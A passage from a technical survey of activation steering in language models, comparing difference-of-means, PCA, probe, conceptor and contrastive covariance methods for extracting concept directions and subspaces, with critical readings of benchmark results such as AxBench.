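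Two details of the design make the gap hard to interpret. First, Im and Li note that their PCA of differences is undefined when all the differences are equal, which is true only of centred PCA. Their results therefore provide little evidence about PCA with random signs. Second, the vectors had different lengths. Each PCA vector had length one and the classifier's vector had a length of one standard deviation, while the difference of means kept its natural length. Multipliers were capped at 3, so a vector that was too short could not be scaled up enough. In the corrigibility data, the classifier's direction was close to the difference of means, but its vector was much shorter. In the same data, the difference between the two sides was mostly at right angles to the PCA directions.

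The difference of means had a smaller advantage in open-ended writing, where GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Im and Li compared ratings under multipliers of +1 and −1. The difference of means produced the largest change for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. The classifier's average change across all seven was larger (1.65 points against 1.09), mainly because of its very large effect on corrigibility.

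Im and Li also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. On these questions, the difference of means lowered that answer's probability by 27 percentage points on average, while the classifier's vector raised it by 8. A vector meant to move negative activations to positive ones may overshoot when the activation is already positive. The size of this harm is uncertain, though. For refusal, the reported fall was 34 points, which is consistent with the reported 88% average over all questions only if these questions made up at most 37% of the test set. The PCA vectors had almost no effect and left accuracy at 64% with either sign, which suggests the share was closer to 64%. The two experiments may have used different steering strengths, which could explain the discrepancy.

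*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unequal lengths by scaling the directions from all four of its simple estimators to length one, then tuning the strength for each method and concept. It uses 500 concepts, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, and 144 training texts per concept. Half of the texts express the concept and half are ordinary replies to unrelated instructions.

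To score steering, a language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a vector gets no credit for producing nonsense that mentions the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They chose the strength using half of the instructions and computed the reported score on the other half.

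| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive examples only | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. One would expect this from the covariance example, but the benchmark does not establish that correlated noise was the cause.

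The last two rows show methods that scored higher than the difference of means. Wu and colleagues trained one direction per concept by gradient descent, both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce text containing it. At test time they added this direction to the activations in the same way as the others, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. So there are better single directions for steering than m, even though m is the best solution to Im and Li's squared-distance problem. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher still.

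The PCA rows are little evidence about PCA of matched pairs, because neither method used them. One method used only positive texts, so it found how those texts differ from one another. The other paired texts at random from the positive and negative sets combined, so about half of its pairs contained two texts from the same set. Before scaling to unit length, the differences in those pairs have a second moment of about 2Σ + ½mmᵀ, where Σ is the covariance within each set and m is the difference between the set means. Pairing each positive text with a random negative one would give 2Σ + mmᵀ, which doubles the weight on the concept. Well-matched pairs would improve on this by also shrinking the covariance term.

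The detection scores may also partly reflect which model wrote each text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones. The test set included harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used related words in other senses, but a classifier that only counted words still reached an AUC of 0.914.

Beaglehole and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a different task. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. Linear and logistic regression both beat the difference of means. PCA produced no valid translations, despite the random signs. The best method took its direction from a non-linear predictor. All the methods succeeded at translating between human languages, with similar ratings.

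Several differences might explain the conflict with AxBench. Beaglehole and colleagues added vectors at every layer instead of one, and they built their training examples from half-finished translations of the same programs. They also tuned the penalty in linear regression, which can keep the result close to m. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why directions learned for classification steer at all, since a direction that separates two classes well can differ from the direction of the shift between them.

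### Which direction detects best

Henry provides a more controlled comparison of estimators for detection, covering 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency, in six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each of the 102 combinations of model and concept had 250 pairs written by language models. For each combination, Henry fitted every estimator to the same 400 activations and tested it on the same 100, all from the same layer, without splitting any pair between the fitting and test sets.

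Logistic regression reached an average AUC of 0.998 and LDA 0.997, against 0.965 for the difference of means. Logistic regression added only 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the difference of means scored at least 0.99, but 0.119 in the 22 where it scored below 0.95.

Most of the weak results were for four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. For the last three, logistic regression did as well as it did on other concepts, so the activations contained the information but the difference of means did not capture it. For deception, both estimators did worse than usual. Henry suspects the deception labels are at fault, because even logistic regression, with more weights than training examples, did not reach a perfect score in any of the six models.

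In a separate test on the same 102 combinations, the difference of means beat uncentred PCA of matched differences by 0.007 in AUC at one layer and 0.005 at another. It was ahead on average in all six models, but the gap is too small to matter in most uses. The gap also grew with the angle between the two directions, as the formula for S predicts:

| Cosine similarity of the two directions | Measurements | Average deficit of PCA in AUC |
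|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 111 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 67 | 0.025 |
| Below 0.90 | 26 | 0.139 |

These group figures don't fit the overall result. Weighted by group size, they imply an average deficit of 0.028, nearly five times the reported one, so the exact figures are doubtful. The trend is strong, though, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The gap also stayed the same as Henry raised the number of training pairs from 10 to 200. This suggests that the estimator finds the wrong axis, because an error from sampling noise would have shrunk with more data.

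### When the direction is unstable

The earlier estimate that 100 to 250 pairs give a stable difference of means does not hold for every model. Henry split each concept's pairs into two halves and compared the directions computed from each half. In seven models the average cosine similarity was between 0.966 and 0.975, but in Gemma 2 2B it was 0.760. The differences in Gemma 2 are spread over many more dimensions, which leaves more noise to average out.

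Henry models the agreement between two halves of n pairs each as

cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

This is the square of the earlier formula for a single estimate, with c = r², because both halves now contain errors. The fitted c was about 49 for a typical concept in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. A similarity of 0.95 requires n = 19c, or about 930 pairs for Gemma 2 2B and 63 for GPT-2. AxBench used Gemma 2 models with 72 texts on each side. It averaged over every token, which reduces the noise, but some of its low steering scores may still be due to poorly estimated directions.

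A direction is also specific to the layer where it was estimated. Henry computed the difference of means at every layer of 29 models and divided each model's layers into regions, each containing a peak in how well the concept separates. The cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of a region averaged only 0.285. Noise in the early layers may explain some of this low similarity, but hardly all of it. A vector extracted at layer 10 may therefore be a poor match for the same concept at layer 20.

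Henry first found that deleting the direction just after a region reduced the final separation more than deleting it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. However, deleting it at these chosen layers reduced the separation more than deleting it at other layers of similar depth in only 263 of 493 comparisons, close to an even split. Most of the original advantage seems to have come from intervening later in the network, so these results do not show that one layer is special.

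### Choosing an estimator

The difference of means is the sensible default for steering with matched pairs. It has the best record among the simple estimators on general behaviours and concepts, has no settings to tune, and gives a vector with a natural length. When it has little effect, the programming result is a good reason to try a regularised regression direction as well, with both vectors scaled to the same length and tuned separately.

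For monitoring, logistic regression or regularised LDA is usually better. Henry's results suggest starting with the difference of means and switching if its AUC on held-out pairs falls below about 0.95. The two fitted methods perform similarly enough that either can be chosen for convenience. Both can exploit any consistent difference between the sides, including a confound, so the held-out test should include texts from another source. The penalty should be chosen on separate validation pairs. In the earlier covariance example, increasing γ from 0 to 1 to 10 changes the direction from (0.78, −0.62) to (0.93, −0.37) to (0.997, −0.07), moving it most of the way from the LDA direction to m.

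Uncentred PCA is the right choice when a researcher knows that two prompts differ in the concept but not which of them is positive, as with pairs of contradictory answers that aren't labelled true or false. The mean of such differences tends to zero, but the order of the prompts within each pair doesn't affect uncentred PCA. A few labelled examples can then determine which way along the direction is positive. PCA can also find subspaces with more than one dimension, which a single mean cannot.

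Researchers who use the difference of means can quickly check it by also computing the uncentred PCA direction. If the cosine similarity between the two is above 0.99, the choice between them hardly matters. If it is below 0.90, something other than the concept varies strongly from pair to pair. To find out what it is, the researcher can run centred PCA, sort the pairs by their coordinate along its top direction, and read the ones at either end.

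## Extracting a subspace of several dimensions

When paired differences vary strongly along some direction other than their mean, the extra variation may come from a confound or from the concept itself. If it comes from the concept, a single direction misses part of the concept, and a researcher needs a subspace of several dimensions. The researcher can use the leading singular vectors of the paired differences, or of the differences between class means. A conceptor is an alternative that shrinks weak directions instead of discarding them.

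### When one direction is too few

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared how the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B represents truth in affirmative and negated statements. A direction found from affirmative statements separated true from false ones with an AUC of 0.981. On negated statements its AUC was 0.079, which means it nearly always scored false statements above true ones. The shift from false to true in affirmative statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415 with the same shift in negated statements. A direction halfway between the two shifts had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. One direction can therefore detect truth in both forms, but representing both shifts takes a two-dimensional subspace.

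Some concepts have subtypes. Sycophancy, for example, covers both agreeing with a user's mistake and flattering the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed a difference of means for each, and another for genuine agreement, where the user is right. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but only 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for flattery stayed nearly orthogonal to both. Steering along any one of the three directions barely changed the other two behaviours.

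By contrast, the single direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) captured agreement in general, and steering with it also reduced agreement with correct claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate the subtypes because they labelled them before taking differences. Where such labels exist, a direction for each label is more useful than a pooled subspace with unlabelled axes.

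Concepts with many values, such as countries, need several dimensions for a different reason. The mean activations of K countries can vary along as many as K − 1 dimensions, but a single direction can only arrange the countries along a line.

Extra dimensions do not always help. On affirmative statements alone, adding a second direction changed Vicidomini's AUC from 0.938 to 0.931 for 45 well-known facts, and from 0.792 to 0.795 for 250 facts that included many obscure ones. Researchers disagree about how many dimensions refusal needs. Appapogu and colleagues say one is often enough, while *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) proposes that it needs several.

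### Singular vectors of the paired differences

Let D be the matrix whose n rows are the paired differences dᵢ. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors it as

D = U diag(s₁, s₂, …) Vᵀ

The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are orthonormal directions in activation space. They are ordered by their singular values, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, where sⱼ² is the sum of the squared coordinates of all n differences along column j. Using the first k columns as W gives the k-dimensional subspace that contains the largest possible share of the differences' total squared length. These columns are also the top eigenvectors of the matrix S from the previous section, so the first one is the uncentred PCA direction.

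The order of the singular vectors can mislead. Suppose half the pairs are affirmative and half negated, and every difference is one of two vectors of length one, t_A or t_N, with cosine similarity c. Then

S = ½(t_A t_Aᵀ + t_N t_Nᵀ)

Its eigenvectors are t_A + t_N, with eigenvalue (1 + c)/2, and t_A − t_N, with eigenvalue (1 − c)/2. For c = −0.415 these eigenvalues are 0.29 and 0.71. The leading singular vector is therefore t_A − t_N, along which truth raises the score of affirmative statements and lowers that of negated ones. The general truth direction, t_A + t_N, along which truth raises both scores, comes second. Vicidomini found this pattern in practice with mixed pairs. The leading singular vector had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_A − t_N and only 0.157 with t_A + t_N, so keeping only that vector would have lost most of the general truth direction.

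The differences are large along a direction with a large singular value, but that direction may not distinguish the two sides well. When Vicidomini mixed facts from two datasets, one direction reached an AUC of 0.638 and two reached 0.651, while logistic regression on the whole activation reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the gap partly to truth having different directions for different subjects. That is plausible, but a probe can also beat a single direction by cancelling correlated noise, as in the earlier covariance example, where the concept had only one dimension. We therefore can't infer how many dimensions the concept has from the size of the gap.

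The recording position also affects the apparent rank. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and recorded the activation there. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that differed, such as "star" or "planet". The average gap between the probe and the single direction then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, so truth looked almost one-dimensional. The AUC was also slightly above chance before the first layer, which suggests that the direction partly encoded the words themselves.

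### Differences between class means

For a concept with several values, the rows of D can be differences between class means. Appapogu and colleagues subtract the mean activation for each value from the mean for every other value, stack the results and take the leading singular vectors. If the K means are μ₁ to μ_K and their average is μ̄, then

Σᵢ<ⱼ (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ = K Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ

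so this procedure finds the same directions as PCA of the K means. The deviations from μ̄ add up to zero, which limits the rank to K − 1. With two classes, only the difference of means remains.

Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same operation to find what nine datasets have in common. They computed a difference of means for one behaviour in each dataset, scaled the nine vectors to length one, stacked them and kept the top singular vector.

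Averaging within each class removes variation between individual examples, some of which may belong to the concept. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared two approaches on maths problems in eleven languages. They built one subspace from the eleven language means, which limited its rank to ten. For the other, they took each activation and subtracted the mean over all translations of the same problem, scaled the remainders to length one and applied PCA, which allows higher ranks. They then measured what fraction of the squared length of a translation difference v lies in the subspace:

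capture = ‖Wᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

Capture was lowest around the middle of each of the four models. Ten directions there captured 24% to 45% on a separate set of problems when found from language means, and 30% to 46% when found with the within-problem method. Ordinary PCA of all activations, without language labels, captured slightly more than the language means in two of the models. Much of the capture therefore came from directions along which activations vary a lot anyway.

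In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, raising the rank from 10 to 100 increased capture from 48% to 74%, while 100 random directions captured 3%. The extra directions contained something systematic, but it may not have been language alone, because translation also changes wording and tokenization.

### How a conceptor works

A projector keeps a direction fully or discards it. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, introduced a gradual alternative. Jaeger wanted to make a recurrent network, an older kind that feeds its state back into itself, reproduce one of several stored patterns on demand. Let the rows of X be n activations and let R = XᵀX/n. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

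(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − Cxᵢ‖² + a⁻²‖C‖²

The first term favours a matrix that reproduces the activations, and the second penalises large entries. The solution is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

C has the same eigenvectors as R. Along each eigenvector, C multiplies an activation's coordinate by σ/(σ + a⁻²), where σ is the mean squared coordinate of the activations along that eigenvector and a is the aperture. This multiplier is always between 0 and 1. The table gives its value for three directions at three apertures.

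| σ | a = 0.1 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.083 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.500 |

With a = 1, the activation (2, 2, 2) becomes (1.8, 1.0, 0.02). A very large aperture turns C into the ordinary projector onto every direction present in the data, and a very small one shrinks every activation towards zero. Multiplying a by ten has the same effect on C as multiplying every activation by ten, which is why Jaeger took the name from photography. An aperture that suits one layer may therefore be far too large for one with longer activations.

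Conceptors can be combined with operations that resemble logic:

NOT C = I − C

C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

NOT turns a multiplier of 0.9 into 0.1. If C and B have the same eigenvectors, AND combines multipliers s and t into st/(s + t − st), so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.82, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.10. "C AND NOT B" therefore keeps directions that are strong in C and weak in B. These operations only loosely resemble ordinary logic, in which "C AND NOT C" would give 0. Here it turns a multiplier of 0.5 into 0.33.

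C has no inverse when there are fewer activations than dimensions, because some multipliers are then exactly zero. Jaeger's general definition of AND uses only the directions that lie in the ranges of both matrices. Two sets of 200 activations in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually share no such direction, so a strict AND is zero. Software can replace the zeros with a small positive number, but the result may then depend on that number. AND NOT is safer because I − B has an inverse.

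Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied the method to language models. They built a separate conceptor for each of several tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, and replaced the activation h with βCh, where β sets the strength. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), this produced the right antonym 53% of the time, compared with 31% for adding a mean vector, and the right capital city 85% of the time, compared with 64%. These are the best results over all layers and settings. An aperture of 0.1 worked best. Postmus and Abreu note that conceptors need more data than vectors do.

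*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) applied "success AND NOT failure" to models that control robots. This worked better than a conceptor built from successes alone, and adding a single mean-difference vector achieved only part of the gain. The paper concludes that the relevant subspace has several dimensions. However, the vector and the conceptor differ in operation as well as rank, so rank may not explain the whole difference.

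### Conceptors built from both poles

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied sentiment, political leaning and depression in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using 100 contrastive pairs per concept. Earlier work built conceptors from one kind of example, but this paper pooled all 200 sentences for each concept, so a sentiment conceptor covered both the positive and the negative pole.

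For sentiment in the Gemma models, the top ten directions of the pooled activations captured at least 95% of the difference of means, while the top ten from either pole alone captured about 10%. The pattern was similar for depression in Gemma, and weaker for political leaning and in Qwen. Simple algebra helps to explain the gap. If Σ is the average covariance within the poles, μ̄ the overall mean and m the difference of means, the pooled matrix is

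R = Σ + μ̄μ̄ᵀ + ¼mmᵀ

The pooled matrix contains a separate term for m, whereas the matrix for the positive pole contains m only as part of the pole's mean, μ̄ + m/2, in which μ̄ is usually much longer than m/2. Pooling would therefore raise capture even for a concept with one dimension, so the result is not evidence that sentiment has several dimensions.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tested the conceptor quota, the average of C's multipliers over all dimensions, as a way to choose a layer without training a probe at each one. At an aperture of 10, the correlation across layers between the quota and the accuracy of probes trained on other datasets was 0.83 to 0.94 for sentiment, 0.71 to 0.95 for political leaning, and 0.85 to 0.96 for depression in Reddit posts. On a clinical depression dataset it was only 0.07 and 0.15 in two of the models, but the probes there were barely more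 accurate than chance at any layer, which left little to predict. A simpler measure, the share of R in its top ten directions, did better than the quota in four of six tests on Gemma 2 2B, but much worse on nearly all the others.

These correlations are useful, but their cause is unclear. The quota uses no labels, and it rises whenever activations get longer, as they often do in deeper layers. Computing the quota for unrelated sentences would show how much of the correlation depends on the concept. In the Gemma models, the sum of the multipliers, averaged over layers, was 196 to 198 out of a maximum of 200. At that aperture the conceptor kept almost every direction that the 200 sentences spanned, so the total mostly reflects the number of sentences. The paper interprets small differences in this total as differences in the complexity of the concepts, which is hard to justify when the totals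 are so close to the maximum.

The team steered the two Gemma models by replacement, which changes h to βCh, and by interpolation, which changes h to (1 − β)h + βCh. They measured the win ratio, the fraction of prompts on which a classifier rated the steered reply higher for the concept than the unsteered one. On 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B, conceptors reached 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for adding vectors. However, these figures are the best of 63 settings for conceptors and the best of four for each additive method, all chosen using the same 50 prompts. If every setting had a true win ratio of 0.5 and the results were independent, the best of 63 would average about 0.67 and the best of four about 0.57.

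A test on 500 new prompts is more informative:

| Concept | 2B, conceptor | 2B, best additive method | 9B, conceptor | 9B, best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Depression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The advantage for sentiment is clear. Most of the other gaps are small relative to the standard error of each figure, which is about 0.02 with 500 prompts.

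Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that conceptors produced degenerate output in 13% of settings with interpolation, the gentler operation, and in 38% with replacement, which achieved higher median win ratios than interpolation. Adding the mean of all the concept sentences produced degenerate output in 58% of settings, or 30% when they first subtracted the mean of neutral sentences. They counted a setting as degenerate if its replies were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered model's, which usually meant repetitive text. The percentages also depend on the range of strengths tested, so they do not show that conceptors in general are more stable than vectors.

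The combined conceptors gave mixed results on multiple-choice questions. "Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. The paper argues that AND works best for concepts whose subspaces overlap. But AND raised the probability of answers that combined both concepts by 0.05 for abortion and LGBTQ rights, which overlap, and by 0.06 for politics and sentiment, which overlap much less.

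### Capturing a vector and adding it

The 95% figure does not imply that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding the vector can, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues infer this from it. Let w be a unit vector, and suppose for simplicity that it is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue s. Replacement turns the coordinate wᵀh into βs(wᵀh), whereas addition turns it into wᵀh + α. With s = 0.95 and β = 2, replacement changes coordinates of −2 and 0 to −3.8 and 0, whereas addition with α = 5 changes them to 3 and 5.

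Replacement therefore cannot reverse the sign of the coordinate or introduce the concept where the coordinate is zero. Interpolation with β below 1, as in these experiments, cannot enlarge the coordinate. If w is not an exact eigenvector, C also mixes in some of the activation's other coordinates, but it still only rescales and combines existing coordinates.

The paper's own results for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference:

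| Method | Win ratio on positive prompts | Win ratio on negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Add positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Add negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

A vector can push every reply towards a chosen pole. The conceptor is less biased towards one pole because its effect depends on the activation it receives, but it did worse than the matching vector on negative prompts. In the multiple-choice politics test, it raised the share of left-leaning answers from 70% to 84% in a model that already leaned left, as one would expect from rescaling.

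The team measured capture for the positive mean minus the negative mean, but the vectors it added in the main steering comparison came from the mean of both poles.

### Choosing the rank

The quickest way to choose the rank is to look at the spectrum, the list of singular values in descending order. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) keeps the fewest directions that account for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values. Another method is to find a gap, where the ratio of one singular value to the next is large. A third is to compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is direction j's share of the sum of squares.

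These rules can give very different ranks. For singular values of 10, 6, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, all three give a rank of 2. If noise adds another 95 values of 0.8, the gap still gives 2, but the effective rank rises to about 12 and the 98% rule keeps 94 directions. A percentage threshold is therefore risky for noisy paired differences in thousands of dimensions.

Measuring how well the subspace represents the concept at each rank is often more informative. *Beyond Language* (2026) applied PCA to concept means and scored how closely the similarities between activations matched shared concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five, but only to 0.374 with 17.

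Resampling shows which directions are stable. The researcher draws pairs at random with replacement, extracts the subspace again, and repeats this many times. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) compares the projectors P and P′ from two such samples with

overlap = tr(PP′)/k

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the one between the closest two directions, one from each subspace, and each later angle comes from the closest two at right angles to those already chosen. An overlap of 1 means that the subspaces coincide, and random subspaces of d-dimensional space average k/d.

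In the noisy example, the overlap might be close to 1 at rank 2 and fall to about 0.67 at rank 3, because the third direction would differ from sample to sample. Comparing projectors is better than comparing individual singular vectors, since two vectors with similar singular values can rotate within a plane that stays fixed. As with a single direction, a consistent confound passes this test.

The last check is behaviour on held-out prompts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that successfully steering or removing a concept with one direction does not show that the concept has only one dimension, because one direction might work equally well on a concept with eight. To estimate the rank, the paper trained subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions to transfer a causal effect and found that five or fewer dimensions were enough in the models tested. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the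 Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tried ranks from 4 to 256 at several steering strengths and weighed the change in the target traits against the loss of coherence. In MAXBENCH, scores changed little between ranks 1 and 16.

A higher rank can look better on one measure and worse on another. While Qwen2.5-7B solved maths problems in eleven languages, Punglia and colleagues weakened the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in later ones. They checked whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the language of the problem:

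| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Rank 10, highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Rank 1, highest joint score | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The rank-10 intervention gave more correct answers, but many were in the wrong language. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rank, because the two settings also differed in strength and the team chose both from 37 settings using the same problems. The 1.6-point gain for rank 1 needs to be confirmed on new problems.

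Each extra dimension may bring in noise or a confound, and removing the subspace then deletes that too, which may affect other behaviours. Extra dimensions also make the subspace a weaker filter when a researcher projects the difference of means onto it to remove unwanted parts. A higher rank keeps more of the original vector, up to all of it at full rank. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this by penalising directions along which other concepts vary. With ordinary singular vectors, it is sensible to start at rank one and add a direction only if it is stable under resampling and improves held-out results once the steering strength is retuned.

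## Filtering out topic, style and other confounds

Data on other concepts can sometimes reveal a consistent confound that resampling can't. Texts about fishing, chemistry and dog training all vary in length and style, so a direction along which all three sets vary probably isn't specific to any of them. Several methods use such comparisons to find directions that a concept shares with unrelated material, and remove those directions from the steering vector.

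### Contrastive PCA

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017) developed the basic idea in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, for images and biological data. One of their datasets contained 5,000 pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 over a photograph of grass. Ordinary PCA found directions that described the grass, and the two digits overlapped along them. They then added a background set of photographs of grass alone, and looked for directions along which the first set varied a lot and the background varied little. Along these directions, the digits separated into two clusters.

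If C_X is the covariance matrix of the target data and C_Y that of the background, contrastive PCA finds the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀC_X v − α vᵀC_Y v

The solution is the top eigenvector of C_X − αC_Y. The weight α sets how strongly the method penalizes directions along which the background varies. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA of the target data, and as α grows the solution moves towards directions along which the background hardly varies. The background need not match exactly, since photographs of bicycles or the sky worked about as well as photographs of grass.

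Choosing α is harder. Abid and colleagues try 40 values, group those that give similar subspaces, and show the user one result from each group. de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* that this procedure gives no way to tell which result is right. They compared happy and angry faces with neutral faces of the same people. At α = 1.7 the method correctly separated the two expressions, but at α = 0.2 it separated people by skin colour instead, and formed cleaner clusters. They propose dividing by the total variance along each direction, which removes the need for α. Steering researchers have labelled concepts, so they can instead choose the weight by testing how well the resulting vector works on held-out prompts.

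### How contrastive covariance steering works

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026). Their method, contrastive covariance steering, needs a set of texts for the target concept and a set for each of several other concepts. It records one activation per text, averaged over its tokens, and then takes four steps.

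**Centring the data.** Let μ_c be the mean activation for concept c, and let μ_G be the average of these means, so that every concept counts equally regardless of how many texts it has. The displacement of concept c is δ_c = μ_c − μ_G.

**Compute each concept's scatter.** This is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the concept's activations h, which works out as

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the concept. Contrastive PCA centres each dataset on its own mean and so keeps only Σ_c. The extra term records how far the concept as a whole lies from the centre.

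**Find the subspace.** For a target t, subtract r times the mean scatter of the other concepts, S̄:

A = S_t − r S̄

The top k eigenvectors of A become the columns of W. They are the directions along which the target's activations are far from the centre and the other concepts' activations are close to it.

Xenos and colleagues project the displacement δ_t to get the steering vector v = WWᵀδ_t. For each token, they scale v to a fraction of the activation's length and add it to the activation.

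For example, let the first axis be the concept and the second be topic. Suppose the target texts lean towards one topic, so that δ_t = (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the topic axis. Let

S_t = [[1.5, 2], [2, 4.5]] and S̄ = diag(0.2, 8)

The other concepts vary a great deal in topic and very little along the first axis. With r = 1,

A = [[1.3, 2], [2, −3.5]]

The top eigenvector is (0.94, 0.34), with eigenvalue 2.02. Projecting δ_t onto it gives the second row of the table, and r = 3 gives the third.

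| r | Top eigenvector of A | Steering vector before scaling | Cosine with topic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 2) | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.94, 0.34) | (1.52, 0.55) | 0.34 |
| 3 | (0.995, 0.097) | (1.18, 0.11) | 0.10 |

At r = 0 the filter changes nothing here, because the target's scatter is largest along its own displacement, so the improvement comes entirely from the penalty. The rank k also matters, because with k = 2 the subspace would be the whole plane and the filter would remove nothing. With k = 1 and v scaled to length one, the displacement determines only the sign of v. Xenos and colleagues ended up with k = 1 for 17 of their 50 AxBench concepts in Llama 3.1 8B.

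### A planted confound

Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a topic confound to test whether the filter removes it without topic labels. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of the same size. One kept the natural mixture of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. As a benchmark, they also used the topic labels to delete the topic direction directly. The scores are on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

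| Vector | Score, balanced topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with topic direction, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered displacement | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Topic deleted using labels | not reported | 0.583 | 0 |

When the topics were skewed, the unfiltered vector lost 46% of its score and the filtered vector lost 12%. The filter's advantage was about 0.05 with balanced topics and 0.24 with skewed ones, as expected if it works by removing the confound. However, the test suits the method, because the comparison data contained the topic variation that the filter relies on. The unfiltered vector could only have pointed towards the topic if the other classes had a different mixture of topics, since centring would have cancelled a shift common to every class.

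### Results on the benchmarks

Xenos and colleagues compared the method with six other steering methods in three models, on truthfulness, 50 AxBench concepts, five personality traits and seven emotions. It had the highest score of any steering method in all 12 combinations of model and task. Its lead over the next best was 48% to 70% on AxBench and 13% to 27% on emotions. On personality in Llama it was negligible, at 83.1 against 82.9. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

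| Method | Truthfulness (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA of the target's activations | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

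In every model, asking for the concept in the prompt still worked best on AxBench, but the filtered vector beat prompting on the other three tasks.

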